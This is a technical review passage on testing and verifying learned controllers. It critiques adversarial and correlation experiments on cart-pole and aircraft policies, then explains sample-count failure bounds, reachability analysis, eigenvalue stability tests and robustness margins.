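In Seo's method, a handwritten policy drives the cart for 500 seconds while the learning algorithm records what happens. The algorithm then computes its own policy from the recording. A simulated attacker multiplies the handwritten policy's force by 1 + λ, with λ between −0.2 and 0.2, but the algorithm calculates as if the force were unaltered. As a defence, the handwritten policy amplifies its response to one randomly chosen state variable at a time, which should make the system harder for the attacker to predict.

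VerifAI drew 500 values of λ. Each value produced a new policy, which had to swing the pole up and balance it. A score above 30 counted as a failure. Policies failed more often when the attack had weakened the force than when it had strengthened it. The defence helped slightly against positive λ and made no significant difference against negative λ.

These 500 runs tested 500 different policies, so their failure rate describes the training procedure under attack, not any one controller. The marginal benefit is also doubtful because Seo divides the runs into seven bins by λ, which leaves only about 71 runs per bin. If the true failure rate in a bin were 30%, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about five percentage points.

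For the second experiment, Seo took the policy with the lowest score from the first and ran it 1,000 times with different physical parameters.

| Parameter | Range | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Pole length | 0.9 to 1.1 m | 0.204 |
| Cart mass | 0.9 to 1.1 kg | 0.194 |
| Pole mass | 0.09 to 0.11 kg | 0.142 |
| Cart's starting position | −1 to +1 m | 0.104 |

The correlation coefficients are too weak to support Seo's ranking of how far each parameter is responsible for the failures. With 1,000 runs, each coefficient has a sampling error of about 0.03, so the top two parameters, pole length and cart mass, are effectively tied. The square of a correlation gives the share of the score's variation that a straight-line relationship explains, and the four squares add up to only 11%. The policy was fixed and nothing else in the set-up appears to be random, so most of the other 89% must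 come from curved effects and combinations of parameters, which correlations detect poorly.

The starting position's last-place ranking is especially doubtful. Its range extends equally far to the left and right of the target. If starting to the left were as harmful as starting the same distance to the right, the two halves of the range would cancel and the correlation would be zero, however large the harm. A narrow band of failures in the middle of a range also hardly affects a correlation. TaxiNet had such a band at the runway crossing, which Fremont and colleagues found by plotting the runs.

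The correlation coefficients also depend on the range over which each parameter is varied. Seo varied the masses and the length by only 10% either way, and a wider range for one of them would probably have raised its correlation. To save computing time, Seo also gave a fixed large penalty to runs in which the cart went beyond 200 metres. A few such runs can dominate a correlation, which then depends on the penalty the engineer happened to choose.

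The 1,000 new runs are fair evidence of how the chosen policy performs within those ranges. Because that policy was the best of 500, the runs don't show how well the algorithm's policies typically perform.

### Seo's aircraft experiments

The second system is a Cessna 172 in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The policy moves the aileron, elevator and rudder to bring the aircraft's pitch and roll to zero, with the throttle fixed at 82%. Each policy learned from 1,200 seconds of flight and was then tested for 20 seconds. The score is the total distance from the target over those 20 seconds, so a slow approach raises it as much as a failure to settle.

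Seo again varied λ, running the defended and undefended algorithms 100 times each. The defence clearly improved the average score for positive λ but not for negative λ. Runs that did not converge received a fixed score of 185. With nine bins, each average covers about 11 runs, so replacing one good run with one that did not converge raises the average by about 16 points. This is almost as large as the difference between Seo's two sample flights, which scored 3.97 and 21.04.

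Seo then flew the policy from the better of those two flights 500 times in varied weather. The score correlated with turbulence at 0.924, with cloud level at 0.552 and with rain at 0.065. Seo calls the turbulence result obvious. Turbulence shakes the aircraft whatever the controller does, so a bad controller could show the same correlation as a good one. Flying a second controller in the same weather would have shown how much of the score was due to the policy.

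Some of the apparent effect of cloud is probably due to turbulence. The squares of their correlations with the score add up to 1.16, but two uncorrelated parameters can't together explain more than all of the variation, so their squares can't add up to more than 1. Cloud and turbulence must therefore have had a correlation of at least 0.19 with each other in the sample, even though Seo meant to draw the weather settings from uniform distributions. Seo explains cloud's correlation of 0.552 by the fact that rain occurs only at high cloud levels, but rain itself had almost no correlation with the score, so it can hardly be the cause.

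### What the score shows about stability

In the flight that scored 3.97, pitch and roll converged to zero. In the flight that scored 21.04, they approached zero but never settled, and the policy kept making large control inputs that swung the aircraft about. Seo identified the difference from the plotted trajectories. The score alone could not have shown it, because a slow but steady approach to the target can produce the same score as a flight that never settles. In the weather tests, the average score stayed between 15 and 20 at every level of rain, but those averages do not show how many of the flights settled.

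The cart-pole threshold can likewise pass a run that never reaches the target and fail one that is converging. Five seconds contain 500 simulation steps, so if the sum includes every step, a score of 30 means an average distance of 0.06. A cart that stands still 5 centimetres from the target, with the pole upright, scores 25 and passes. A run whose distance is 1 at the start of the window and shrinks by 1% at every step scores 99 and fails. Scoring the two halves of the window separately would distinguish these runs, because the first would score 12.5 in each half, while the second would score about 92 and then 7.

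Seo also criticises the score because it can penalise movement towards the target more than rest in the wrong place. In the cart-pole example, a pole that hangs motionless is π, or 3.14, from the target at every step. To swing up in one go with the cart held still, Seo's pole would have to pass the bottom at about 7.7 radians per second, which would put it 8.3 from the target at that moment. Seo suggests scoring with the training cost instead. That would match the test to what the policy learned to do, but a low cost doesn't guarantee convergence, as the doubling system showed.

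A better approach is to include settling in the specification, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini et al., 2026) describes a yearly competition between falsification tools that includes such a test. A neural network has to hold a levitating magnet at a position that changes during the run. Whenever the magnet is off by more than a set tolerance, it must return within two seconds and then stay inside the tolerance for at least one second. Each tool had ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations.

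With a tolerance of about 3% of the target position, random sampling found a violation in all ten attempts. With a tolerance of about 4%, it found one in four of the ten. At this looser tolerance, a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to propose the next inputs found a violation in all ten attempts, after 170 simulations on average. A tool based on Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the earlier scores, found none in any attempt. If it had been the only tool available, the controller would have appeared to meet the looser requirement. Both requirements are weaker than asymptotic stability because they allow a permanent error within the tolerance.

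In the same competition, a recurrent neural network had to keep the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5 for the last five seconds of a 35-second run. No tool that attempted this problem found a violation, but the searches covered only inputs between 3.99 and 4.01.

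## Bounds on performance from sample counts and reachable sets

If random, independent runs produce no failures, the number of runs alone puts an upper limit on the failure rate, whereas a search that finds no failure does not show how rare failures are. Engineers can also compute reachable sets, which cover every starting state in a region, including states that random runs would almost never hit. These sets apply only to a model of the system, and usually only for a limited time.

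### The failure rate after a clean test

Suppose that a policy fails in a fraction p of runs under randomly drawn conditions. One run is clean with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^N. After N clean runs, an engineer can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which that probability is below 0.05. The largest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

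The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A thousand clean runs therefore bound the failure rate at about 0.3%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the engineer needs about three million clean runs, which would take almost a year on one simulator at ten seconds each.

A policy that fails in more than 0.3% of runs has less than a 5% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The 95% figure therefore describes how reliably the test catches such policies, and passing the test does not imply that a policy is 95% likely to be safe.

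When some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method applies the same reasoning. The upper limit is the largest p at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, has a probability of at least 5%. For the cart-pole controller that failed in 38 of 1,000 VerifAI runs, this limit is about 5% if the sampling was random.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, calculate how many runs an engineer needs to show, at 90% confidence, that a policy fails at most 5% of the time:

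| Failures observed | Runs needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 5%, and the engineer plans 45 runs but extends the test to 77 after seeing one failure. The policy then passes with probability 14.5% instead of 10%, and further extensions would raise that probability again.

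### Bounds on an average score

For a score instead of a pass or fail, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee. If every run's score lies between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true average ≥ observed average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.039 of the score's range. On a task scored from 0 to 1,000, an observed average of 949 would mean, with 95% confidence, that the true average is at least 910. Halving the gap between the observed average and the bound takes four times as many runs.

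The inequality uses only the range of the scores, so it is valid for any distribution but loose when most scores lie close together. The engineer must know the range beforehand, which is a problem for an unstable closed loop because its cost can grow with every step of the run.

### Certifying a policy from the outside

GS and colleagues combine both bounds in a procedure for buyers who cannot inspect the policy they are buying. A telecom operator, for instance, may receive the software that tilts its antennas as a sealed program. The operator can send it states and get actions back, but can't see the network or the reward that the vendor used in training. The procedure has four steps:

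1. Define failure. A run fails if the policy does not achieve its task or if the safety cost over the run exceeds a budget. Counting both stops a policy from looking safe merely because its runs end early.
2. Simulate 10,000 runs without noise. The policy passes if the Clopper–Pearson limit on its failure rate is at most 5%.
3. Repeat the test with noise on the observations, the actions or both, in a grid of nine settings. The settings that pass make up the policy's "operational design domain".
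4. For each performance measure, compute Hoeffding's bound on the average.

The bounds require independent runs, so the simulator starts each run from a new random state. With nine settings, there are nine bounds that could be wrong. To keep the chance of any error below 10%, GS and colleagues allow each bound a ninth of that, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

The 12 policies came from training four algorithms on each of three simulated robots: an ant, a car and a point robot. Only two policies passed when tested without noise. On the ant, a policy trained with the TRPO algorithm failed at its task in 1.5% of runs but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%. A variant of TRPO that penalises safety costs during training failed in 0.8% of runs by either criterion, with an upper limit of 1.0%. The same variant passed on the point robot with a failure rate of 2.9%, but the rate rose to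 39% when the observations had random noise scaled to 5% of each variable's range.

On the car, this variant failed the test without noise, with an observed rate of 4.60% and a limit of 5.10%. It passed with 5% noise on its actions (limit 4.93%) and with 10% noise (limit 4.84%), so the certificate formally covers the car only when its actuators are imprecise. This difference is probably due to chance, because each rate has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points. When a policy's true failure rate is close to the threshold, chance partly determines the boundary of its certified domain.

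The bounds on reward were much less useful for two of the robots. On the point robot, the TRPO variant earned 21.7 on average, but the guaranteed average was −278. The gap of 300 implies that GS and colleagues assumed rewards could span a range of 20,000 points. Narrowing the gap to one point would take about 900 million runs. On the ant, the average reward was 2,881, and the same gap left a guaranteed average of 2,581.

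### What sampled bounds leave out

A bound becomes biased if the engineer uses the same runs to choose the policy. Suppose 500 policies all have a true failure rate of 10%, and each gets 30 test runs. About 21 of them will have no failures, and the engineer would conclude that each of these fails at most 9.5% of the time. Choosing the policy with the fewest failures will therefore almost always produce a false bound. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again on new runs, as Seo did with the best of 500 cart-pole policies. The correction that GS and colleagues use covers the nine noise settings for one policy, but not a buyer's choice among the four policies for each robot.

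The bound also applies only to the tested duration and distribution of conditions. The doubling system's optimal policy for γ = 0.3 passed a ten-step test even though the state diverges. It would also pass 1,000 such tests from starts drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, suggesting a failure rate below 0.3%. If the same runs continued to step 50, the state would exceed the limit of 5 in about 89% of them. More ten-step runs would tighten the bound without detecting these later failures.

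Engineers can estimate the rate of rare failures with fewer runs by directing the sampling towards dangerous conditions. Suppose a controller fails only in gusts that occur in one run in 10,000. The engineer can simulate such gusts in half of the runs and count each failure as 0.0002 of a failure, the ratio of the gusts' true frequency to their frequency in the test. The weighted count gives an unbiased estimate of the true rate, as long as the test can reach every kind of failure. Falsification also directs the sampling, but its failure count does not give a rate without such weights. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long durations among the field's open problems.

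### Following a whole set of states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states instead of a single one. For each later step, it computes a set that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can then be in. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains the calculation for policies that are neural networks:

1. Bound each neuron. A common type outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. If z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the output lies between 0 and the straight line (z + 1)/2.
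2. Combine these bounds layer by layer. The result is two linear functions of the state, one always above the network's output and one always below it.
3. Insert both functions into the system's equations of motion, and find the largest and smallest value that each state variable can have at the next step. For a linear system, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.
4. Use the resulting box of states as the starting set for the next step.

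If no box touches an unsafe region and the last one lies inside the goal, the engineer has proved that every starting state in the original set reaches the goal safely. If a box touches an unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the boxes are larger than the true reachable sets.

The calculation can include sensor noise and outside disturbances, but only if they have known limits. For noise without a limit, Everett suggests using a confidence interval as the limit, which makes the proof partly statistical again. If the noise has an independent 99.9% chance of staying within the interval at each step, it has only an 82% chance of staying within it for all of a 200-step run.

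### Why the sets grow and what splitting costs

The doubling system shows how the excess accumulates. Suppose the network outputs exactly u = −1.5x, so the closed loop halves the state at every step, and the starting states lie between −1 and 1. After one step, the true range is −0.5 to 0.5.

Suppose the engineer bounds the network on its own. Its output lies within ±1.5, and 2x lies within ±2, so the next state must lie within ±3.5. This range allows for impossible combinations, such as x = 1 with u = 1.5. Each further step multiplies the range by 3.5. After five steps, the bound is ±525, while the true state is within ±0.03.

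Linear bounds avoid most of this because they preserve the relation between state and action. If u is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of −1.5x, then the next state is within 0.1 of 0.5x. The successive limits on the state are now 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25. They shrink because this closed loop contracts strongly, but they never fall below 0.2. In a loop that expands the state, each step would magnify the earlier errors and add a new one.

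A larger set also makes the network's bounds looser. For the neuron in step 1, the upper line is up to 0.5 above the true output when z ranges over ±1, but at most 0.05 above it when z ranges over ±0.1 and the line is redrawn for that range. Looser bounds on the action then make the next box wider still.

Splitting the starting set into cells and following each one separately reduces the error. With the crude method above, 16 equal cells give a range of ±0.69 after one step instead of ±3.5. But each cell still grows by a factor of 3.5 per step, so the split delays the growth by only about two steps.

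Everett compares several methods on a double integrator, a system whose state is position and velocity and whose control is acceleration. The policy is a network with two layers of five neurons. The error is the area of the computed box divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Network and dynamics bounded separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
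| Bounded together, linear program | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Linear program, 16 cells | 0.26 | 34 |
| Bounded together, semidefinite program | 43 | 207 |
| Semidefinite program, 16 cells | 670 | 12 |

A semidefinite program is slower to solve than a linear program but gives tighter bounds. On this system, the linear program with splitting was about six times as accurate as the semidefinite program without splitting, and it took less than a hundredth of the time.

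Splitting takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving the range of each of n variables gives 2^n cells, which is 16 for the four-variable cart-pole and 4,096 for a system with twelve variables. Dividing each of the cart-pole's ranges into ten parts gives 10,000 cells. Everett describes a way to reduce the computation by using simulated runs to find the cells that extend the outer boundary and splitting those first. Even so, splitting works best when only a few variables are uncertain.

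### Worst case, average and convergence

Reachable sets also bound the score. In the example with the limits 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, suppose each step adds a penalty of x². The total over those four states is at most 1 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 1.61 from any start. The true worst case is 1.33, and the average over evenly spread starts is 0.44. Random runs would estimate the average accurately but would not establish the worst case. The bound of 1.61 is guaranteed to cover the worst case, but it is a poor guide to how the policy usually performs because it is nearly four times the average.

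Neither figure covers the fifth step. The proof extends to unlimited time only if the set at one step lies inside the set at the previous step. In the example, ±0.6 lies inside ±1, so ±1 is an invariant set, meaning that no trajectory that starts in it can ever leave.

Finding an invariant set does not prove convergence. The rule that turns x into −x also maps the range ±1 into itself, but a nonzero state alternates between two values forever. In the example, the limits tend to 0.2, which proves that the state ends up close to the target but not that it converges to it.

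### Safety or stability

Seo nevertheless counts reachability analysis as stability verification, probably because Seo defines stability verification as monitoring during learning. One of the two works that Seo cites for the method, by Gillula and Tomlin, fits this definition because it uses reachability to keep a quadrotor safe while it learns. However, the work's title mentions "guaranteed safe online learning" rather than stability.

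Seo's description also merges two techniques. One bounds a neural network's outputs over a set of inputs, as in Everett's first two steps. The other, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, solves a differential equation to find, for example, the states from which a system can no longer avoid an unsafe region. Seo writes that it tests the system's margin "from optimality", which is neither a safety nor a stability property.

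Most other authors treat reachability as a method for proving safety. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, by Tran, Cai and colleagues, uses it to find the starting conditions from which a system with a learned controller is safe. Everett calls reachability a standard part of safety verification and lists work on stability separately. Bacci's thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), contrasts safety with performance, meaning how quickly and efficiently a policy solves its task, but its abstract describes its results as guarantees over performance.

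This overlap is harmless if the engineer states which property is being claimed. A reachable set that avoids an unsafe region for 20 steps proves safety for those 20 steps, and a bound on the cost over the same steps is a worst-case performance claim. An invariant set around the target comes closer to stability, but asymptotic stability requires arbitrarily small invariant sets around the target, as well as convergence to it.

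### How large a system, and for how long

The computation needed for reachability analysis grows quickly with the number of states it has to distinguish. Bacci divides the starting states into regions and computes an upper limit on the failure probability for each, which combines set-based and probabilistic reasoning. For comparison, Bacci also listed every state individually, to three decimal places. This became impractical after six time steps, when computing times exceeded five hours, so the thesis groups states together.

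*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) directly compares sampling with reachability analysis. Its controller for a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, which gives a failure rate below 0.3%. Reachability analysis could not certify the controller, because the computed reachable set touched an unsafe region after only three steps.

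Their method, ReachECO, then works backwards from the possible failure to find an earlier action that would avoid it. It changes the policy only in the affected parts of the state space and repeats the analysis. For the car, this took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, some of which the sampled runs had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues point out that these cells may correspond to rare real failures or only to the excess in the computed sets, and the analysis cannot distinguish between the two.

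ReachECO avoids having to bound a network's output by using controllers with coarsely rounded inputs, which give the same action for all states that round to the same values. On a cruise-control task with two state variables, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and, for each one, found a set of states that the closed loop never leaves. This proves that the car will never hit the vehicle in front, if the model is right. The proof doesn't cover whether the car settles at a steady distance. The repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

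Another approach is to train the policy so that it is easier to verify. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, compute the reachable boxes after every training update and add their volume to the training loss. The boxes depend smoothly enough on the network's weights that the algorithm can adjust the weights to shrink the boxes. Other terms in the loss pull the boxes towards the goal and away from obstacles. The policies learn from these loss terms alone, without a reward from simulated runs, so this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

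Chaudhury and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simple vehicle, one with a high weight on the volume term and one with a low weight. The vehicle behaved almost identically under both, but the computed boxes were much tighter with the high weight. A policy can therefore become easier to verify with little change in its performance. They used this method to verify a vehicle with three state variables for 24 steps and a simplified quadrotor with six for 20 steps, or eight seconds.

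They also added a term that rewards small changes in the boxes from one step to the next. For the vehicle, the box at step 23 then lay inside the box at step 22, which proves that the vehicle stays there indefinitely. But that box is 5.5 units long and the goal is a square with sides of one unit, so the vehicle might still circle or drift outside the goal forever.

Training in stages can also extend the time over which a controller is verified safe. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) describes a method that first trains a policy to be verifiably safe for a short time, then repeatedly lengthens that time. The method reuses results from earlier checks and trains several controllers for different starting states, so each proof covers a smaller set.

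These figures are hard to compare because, as Marzari and colleagues note, multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks. A 20-step proof can cover eight seconds or a fraction of a second, and a strongly contracting system is easier to verify than an expanding one of the same size. Kresse and colleagues say the most important remaining challenge for their method is extending it to systems with more state variables.

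## Eigenvalues, marginal stability and stability margins

Reachability analysis can take minutes even for a small system. If an engineer only needs to know whether the closed loop converges from states very close to its target, they can linearize the system and the policy and compute the eigenvalues of one matrix, which takes a fraction of a second with a dozen state variables.

### The eigenvalue test

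The test has four steps:

1. Find the equilibrium. At the target, the policy must output exactly the action that holds the system there. Most neural networks add constants (biases) to their neurons' inputs, and these can shift the equilibrium away from the target. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, leave out the biases to prevent this.
2. Differentiate the system's equations at the equilibrium. For small deviations x and u, the next state is then approximately Ax + Bu, where A and B are matrices.
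3. Differentiate the policy at the same point, which gives a matrix K with u ≈ −Kx. Machine-learning software computes these slopes automatically.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of A − BK, the matrix that turns each small deviation into the next one.

A real eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales the state in some direction at every step. With a complex pair, the state also rotates, and the pair's magnitude is the scaling factor per step. The closed loop is asymptotically stable near the equilibrium if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane, meaning that its magnitude is below 1. If any eigenvalue lies outside the circle, the equilibrium is unstable. In continuous time, the boundary is the imaginary axis, and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

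Suppose a cart on a frictionless track has position p and velocity v. Each step adds the velocity to the position and the force u to the velocity. The policy, linearized at the target, is u = −0.25p − kv, where k is how strongly it brakes.

| k | Eigenvalues | Magnitude | Motion of the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 ± 0.5i | 1.12 | Swings that grow by 12% per step |
| 0.25 | 0.875 ± 0.48i | 1 | Swings that never die out |
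| 1 | 0.5 (twice) | 0.5 | Converges to the target |

All three policies push a resting cart towards the target, but only the third brings it to rest there.

The result holds only near the equilibrium. Suppose a policy controls the doubling system with u = −1.5 tanh(x). Its slope at zero is −1.5, so the eigenvalue is 0.5. But because the action can never exceed 1.5 in magnitude, the state converges only from starts within about ±1.29 and diverges from any start further out. Engineers can't find this limit from the eigenvalue and usually need a Lyapunov function. The linearised loop can supply a first candidate, as it does for a pendulum in *Stochastic Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees for Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024).

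### On the unit circle

Without any control, the cart's matrix is

[1 1; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Both eigenvalues are 1. If the cart starts at the target with a velocity of 1, its position after k steps is k, so it drifts away without limit. The matrix [1 0; 0 1] has the same two eigenvalues, but it leaves every state where it is. The difference lies in the eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches. The second matrix has two independent ones, while the cart's matrix has one, and a state that starts in any other direction keeps growing.

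A discrete-time linear system is therefore marginally stable when no eigenvalue lies outside the unit circle, at least one lies on it, and every repeated eigenvalue on the circle has as many linearly independent eigenvectors as its multiplicity. The cart with k = 0.25 meets these conditions, the last because its two eigenvalues differ. The doubling system at γ = 1/3, where the state never changes, also meets them.

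For a non-linear system, an eigenvalue on the circle settles nothing if the others lie inside. Compare two rules for a single number x:

- The next state is x − x³. From 0.5, the state runs 0.375, 0.322, 0.289 and converges to zero.
- The next state is x + x³. From 0.5, the state runs 0.625, 0.869, 1.53, 5.08 and diverges.

Both rules have slope 1 at zero. If the slope were 0.9, the linear part would remove a tenth of x at every step, and near zero the cubic term would be too small to make up for it. With a slope of exactly 1, the linear part leaves x unchanged, so the cubic term determines whether x converges to zero. Even the first rule converges so slowly that after 1,000 steps the state is still about 0.022.

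An eigenvalue rarely falls exactly on the unit circle by chance, but some tasks cause it to. If a policy balances a pole on a cart without using the cart's position, moving the cart and pole together along the track does not change the loop's behaviour. The loop therefore has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and the policy does not bring the cart back to its original position, however well it balances the pole.

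### Kinks in a ReLU network

ReLU neurons output max(0, z), which has slope 0 for negative z, slope 1 for positive z and no defined slope at the kink, z = 0. If no neuron is at its kink when the system is at equilibrium, the policy is exactly linear nearby and the eigenvalue test works as before. If a neuron is at its kink, the policy may have no single matrix K at the equilibrium.

Leaving out a network's biases keeps the equilibrium at the target, but the network's derivative is often undefined there. When the state is zero, the input to every neuron is also zero, so every neuron is at its kink.

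Testing each linear piece separately is not enough. Consider a system whose next output depends on the action and on the output one step earlier:

y(k+1) = −0.9y(k−1) + u(k), with u = −0.3y − 1.3 max(0, y).

The policy contains one ReLU neuron and has a slope of −0.3 when y is negative and −1.6 when y is positive. With either slope alone, the system is linear and stable, because both eigenvalues have magnitude 0.95. But if y is 0 and then 1, its next values are −1.6, −0.42, 1.57, −2.13, −0.77 and 2.15. The positive peaks eventually grow by about 26% every three steps. Starting closer to zero doesn't prevent this growth, because halving the initial values halves the whole trajectory.

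One remedy is to keep the kinks away from the target. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), which introduced Viper, suggests training its decision trees to branch further from the target, so that a local stability proof can cover a larger region. Another remedy is to allow for every slope between those on either side of the kink, as the slope bounds below do.

### A margin instead of a boundary

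Eigenvalues inside the unit circle prove that the model is locally stable. Their distance from the circle doesn't measure how much model error the system can tolerate before it becomes unstable, but stability margins do. Zribi, Chtourou and Djemel (2015) compute such a margin in *A New PID Neural Network Controller Design for Nonlinear Processes*, although Seo cites the paper for marginal stability.

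For a linear system P with a controller C, the standard definition of their margin is

b = 1 / ‖ [I; C] (I + PC)⁻¹ [I P] ‖.

I is the identity matrix, and the double bars stand for the largest factor by which the closed loop can amplify a signal. The margin b lies between 0 and 1. The loop stays stable under every model error smaller than b, if the engineer writes P as a normalised fraction and measures the error in its numerator and denominator together. Zribi and colleagues' formula for b omits the norm and the inverse, so it gives a matrix instead of a number, but the robustness condition they print just before it implies the standard definition.

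For the doubling system with u = −Kx, the margin works out as follows:

| K | Eigenvalue | Margin b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 2.99 | −0.99 | 0.001 |

At K = 1 the loop is marginally stable, and its stability margin b is zero. At K = 2 the eigenvalue is at the centre of the unit circle, and in the model the state reaches the target in one step. Yet this policy tolerates less model error than K = 1.62, which is also the optimal policy without discounting. Zribi and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that b above 0.3 generally indicates good robustness. No policy of the form u = −Kx exceeds 0.3 for the doubling system, so a low b may be due more to a system that is hard to control than to a bad policy.

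Their controller is a PID controller, a standard type that responds to the tracking error, its sum over time and its rate of change. Gradient descent adjusts the three gains during operation, so this isn't reinforcement learning. Each adjustment also includes a fraction β of the previous one, known as momentum, which the margin controls:

β = β₀ exp(−b).

With β₀ = 0.8, the momentum is 0.8 when the margin is zero and would fall to 0.29 at a margin of 1. The gains therefore change faster when the loop is fragile. Zribi and colleagues tested the rule on two simulated chemical reactors:

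| Momentum | Tracking error, first reactor | Tracking error, second reactor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 69.1 |
| Fixed | 1.06 | 60.6 |
| Set by the margin | 0.95 | 50.59 |

They label these figures mean square errors, but their formula gives half the sum of the squared errors, which grows with the length of the run. They also report better margins with the adaptive rule. The comparison doesn't show that the margin caused the improvement, because the rule also lowers the momentum below β₀, and a lower fixed momentum might have worked as well.

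The rule doesn't guarantee stability either. Momentum repeats part of the last adjustment even if that adjustment reduced the margin, and the formula doesn't prevent b from reaching zero. In addition, the margin is defined for a linear P, while both reactors are non-linear, so b can describe only a linear approximation.

### Gain, phase and disk margins

Aviation regulators commonly state robustness requirements as gain and phase margins. The gain margin is how much the actuator's strength can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. With K = 1.62, the doubling system stays stable as long as the actuator delivers between 62% and 185% of the commanded action. The phase margin is how far the response can lag behind the command before the system becomes unstable.

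As Junnarkar and colleagues point out, a loop can have large margins of both kinds and still become unstable after a tiny change in gain and phase together. They therefore use the disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes. It multiplies the command by an unknown complex number, whose magnitude represents a change in gain and whose angle represents a lag. For the symmetric version of the disk, a margin of size α guarantees stability for every gain between

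(2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α).

With α = 0.5, for example, the actuator may deliver anything from 60% to 167% of the command.

Junnarkar and colleagues train a policy with a guaranteed disk margin by alternating between two steps. They first improve the reward with a reinforcement-learning update. They then use a semidefinite program to try to certify the margin, and if that fails, they use a second program to replace the policy with a nearby one that has a certificate. The method needs a linear model of the system, optionally with added non-linear parts that have known bounds. The training simulator can be more detailed than that model, but the guarantee applies only to the model and the errors within the disk.

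### The policy as an unknown gain

The semidefinite programs replace each neuron with a range of possible gains instead of analysing the network's exact behaviour. Kretchmar had already applied this approach to reinforcement learning in 2000.

The simplest result of this kind is the small-gain theorem. Suppose two stable components feed each other, and the first amplifies any signal by a factor of at most η₁ and the second by at most η₂. If η₁η₂ is below 1, a signal shrinks on every trip round the loop, so the loop is stable. A product above 1 does not determine whether the loop is stable, because signals in a feedback loop can cancel each other. Kretchmar concludes that a loop with gains of 2 and 5 is unstable because a signal would grow tenfold per trip, but this does not follow from the gains alone.

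The theorem requires each component to be stable by itself, which excludes the uncontrolled doubling system. Kretchmar therefore starts with an ordinary linear controller that already stabilises the system. The neural network adds a correction to the controller's output, and reinforcement learning adjusts only that correction.

The network's hidden neurons compute tanh(z), whose ratio to z always lies between 0 and 1. Kretchmar replaces each neuron with an unknown gain in that range. If the loop is stable for all such gains, it is stable with the real network. This condition is less strict than the small-gain theorem because it accounts for where each neuron sits in the loop. The result is a number µ whose reciprocal is the size of the smallest deviation that could destabilise the loop, relative to the allowed range, so a µ below 1 proves stability.

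To cover learning, Kretchmar also treats the weights as uncertain. The algorithm finds a range around each current weight within which the loop stays stable, trains until a weight reaches the edge of its range, and then computes new ranges.

In one test, the controller had to move a mass on a spring to a changing target position. The learned correction reduced the summed squared error from 246.6 to 76.3. Training without the stability check produced a similar final policy, but at one point during training, when µ was 1.3, the policy drove the mass into large, unending oscillations. A µ above 1 shows only that some gains in the allowed range would destabilise the system, so the simulated oscillation is better evidence of instability.

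The second test shows the harm that a lack of robustness can cause. It uses a distillation column, which separates two chemicals. Kretchmar assumed that the model's value for the strength of each of the column's two inputs could be wrong by up to 20%. In the "simulated plant", one input was 20% stronger than in the model and the other was 20% weaker.

| Controller | Squared error on the model | Squared error on the simulated plant |
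|---|---|---|
| Inverts the model exactly | 0.019 | 0.646 |
| Robust linear controller | 0.257 | 0.286 |
| Robust controller with learned correction | – | 0.243 |

The first controller was by far the best on the model and the worst on the plant. The learned correction lowered the robust controller's error by 15%.

Kretchmar admits that the µ calculations aren't strict proofs, because the available Matlab software assumed that each unknown gain was linear and constant. But a tanh neuron's gain changes with its input. A second method, based on integral quadratic constraints, allows for such changes. These constraints are inequalities, summed over time, that a component's input and output must satisfy together. Kretchmar confirmed the spring result with this method but describes only the µ test for the distillation column.

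### Bounds on the policy's slopes

Kretchmar's check uses the network's actual weights, so it becomes slow for large networks and needs repeating as they learn. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, need only limits on the policy's slopes, meaning how much each action can change per unit change in each state variable. Their certificate has three conditions:

- The linear part of the system is stable without the learned policy, and any non-linear part satisfies known bounds.
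- Each slope of the policy stays between a lower and an upper limit throughout the region of interest.
- A semidefinite program built from the model and these limits has a solution.

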